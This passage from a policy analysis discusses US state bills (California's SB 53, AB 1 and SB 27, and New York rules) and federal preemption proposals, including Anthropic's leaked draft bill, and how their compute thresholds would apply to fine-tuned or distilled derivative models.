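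Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, examines two bills. AB 1, the ASSURE Act, comes from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, with the Assembly's speaker as co-author. Mowshowitz strongly supports it because he thinks it brings SB 53 closer to what it should have been, and he expects further technical corrections. SB 27, from Senator Josh Becker, is more aggressive. It would limit the share of computing power that labs spend on AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models in AI research. These provisions would slow the development of stronger models and have little to do with a company that fine-tunes an existing one. AB 1 seems the more natural place for an amendment on derivatives, since it builds on SB 53's transparency scheme.

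New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules without new legislation. It could define "substantially modified", say how the compute test applies when two companies train the same model in turn, and specify who counts as the deployer when a customer fine-tunes a model on a lab's servers. It can't lower the threshold from 10^26 operations or restore the distillation clause, because a rule has to stay within the statute. The department can therefore clarify the current law considerably but extend its coverage only slightly. California's definitions are nearly identical, so a careful New York rule could influence how companies read both laws.

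### Federal bills and the state laws

Congress could replace all of these rules. According to CSIS, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with onerous ones. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a light federal framework that would override existing and future state laws. The funding threat may discourage states, but only Congress or a court can set aside SB 53.

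A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state and local laws "specifically regulating AI-model development" for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the draft but have not introduced it. SB 53 would be an obvious candidate for override, although California could argue that requiring a report at deployment regulates release rather than development.

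The wording would matter a great deal for derivatives. Fine-tuning and distillation are model development in the ordinary sense, so a state rule for modifiers would probably be preempted along with SB 53. A state rule for hospitals or banks that deploy agents would be more likely to survive, because it regulates use. If the federal framework covered only the largest developers, modifiers as such could go unregulated for three years.

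Politico published Anthropic's leaked draft bill on 16 October, after the company had circulated it to a small number of congressional offices. The draft treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). That threshold is a tenth of the state threshold, and it would bring the Claude models that Kaplan described back into scope if they took more than 10^25 operations to train.

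The bill's threshold could also cover well-known derivatives. Cursor's own training for Composer 2.5 took about 1.7 × 10^25 operations, as estimated from public figures, so the model would exceed the threshold even without the compute used to train its base, Kimi K2.5. Composer 2 would exceed it only if the base model's compute counted, which would raise its total from 9 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25. Assuming the bill had no separate test of company size, whether it covered Composer 2 would depend on whether inherited compute counts. California's drafters left that question open, so Congress would need to settle it in the text.

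David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to President Trump, objects that the lower threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks puts leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and fears that compliance costs would favour the richest labs. Kaplan's figures weaken the comparison with leading models, because they show that a company can advance the frontier with less than 10^26. Sacks is right that a fixed threshold will cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. A revenue threshold like the one in the state laws would exempt most startups, including any that release something dangerous.

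Safety advocates criticized the same draft as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, another proposal from Obernolte and Trahan. Hashim argues that the draft could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today, because the government would have to persuade a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Even a successful order would come too late for an open-weight model, because others could keep modifying copies they had already downloaded.

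Anthropic has defended the draft's aims while promising to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. Cimino wants any override of state law to be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and to come only with a very strong federal standard. States would keep their laws on child protection, whistleblowers and liability. But he says a common federal standard could suitably cover public disclosure of testing and incident reporting, which are the core of SB 53. Mowshowitz replies that the draft was nowhere near strong enough to justify overriding state law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company accepted that its wording on state laws was imprecise and agreed to rewrite it.

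Cimino also says that the draft took its risk threshold directly from California law. If that threshold remains, a federal act could cover more models than SB 53 but still omit the same everyday agent failures that SB 53 does.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), sets out five principles for federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in labs, limits on the speed at which AI can improve itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. None is specifically about modified models. He describes the first as covering commercially released models, which could include a derivative that a company sells. The last two concern building much stronger models, so a lab could fully comply with them while another company fine-tuned the lab's latest release into a better hacking agent.

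ARI's approach to preemption would leave states the most room to deal with that case. Under it, a weak federal law would override no state rules on frontier AI, and even a strong one would override only rules on the function Congress takes over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk. If Congress regulated only the developers of base models, states could still require a modifier to disclose what it had changed. Companies would then face different rules in different states, which supporters of broad preemption most want to avoid. But California, New York and Illinois have so far copied most of one another's wording, so the differences might stay small.
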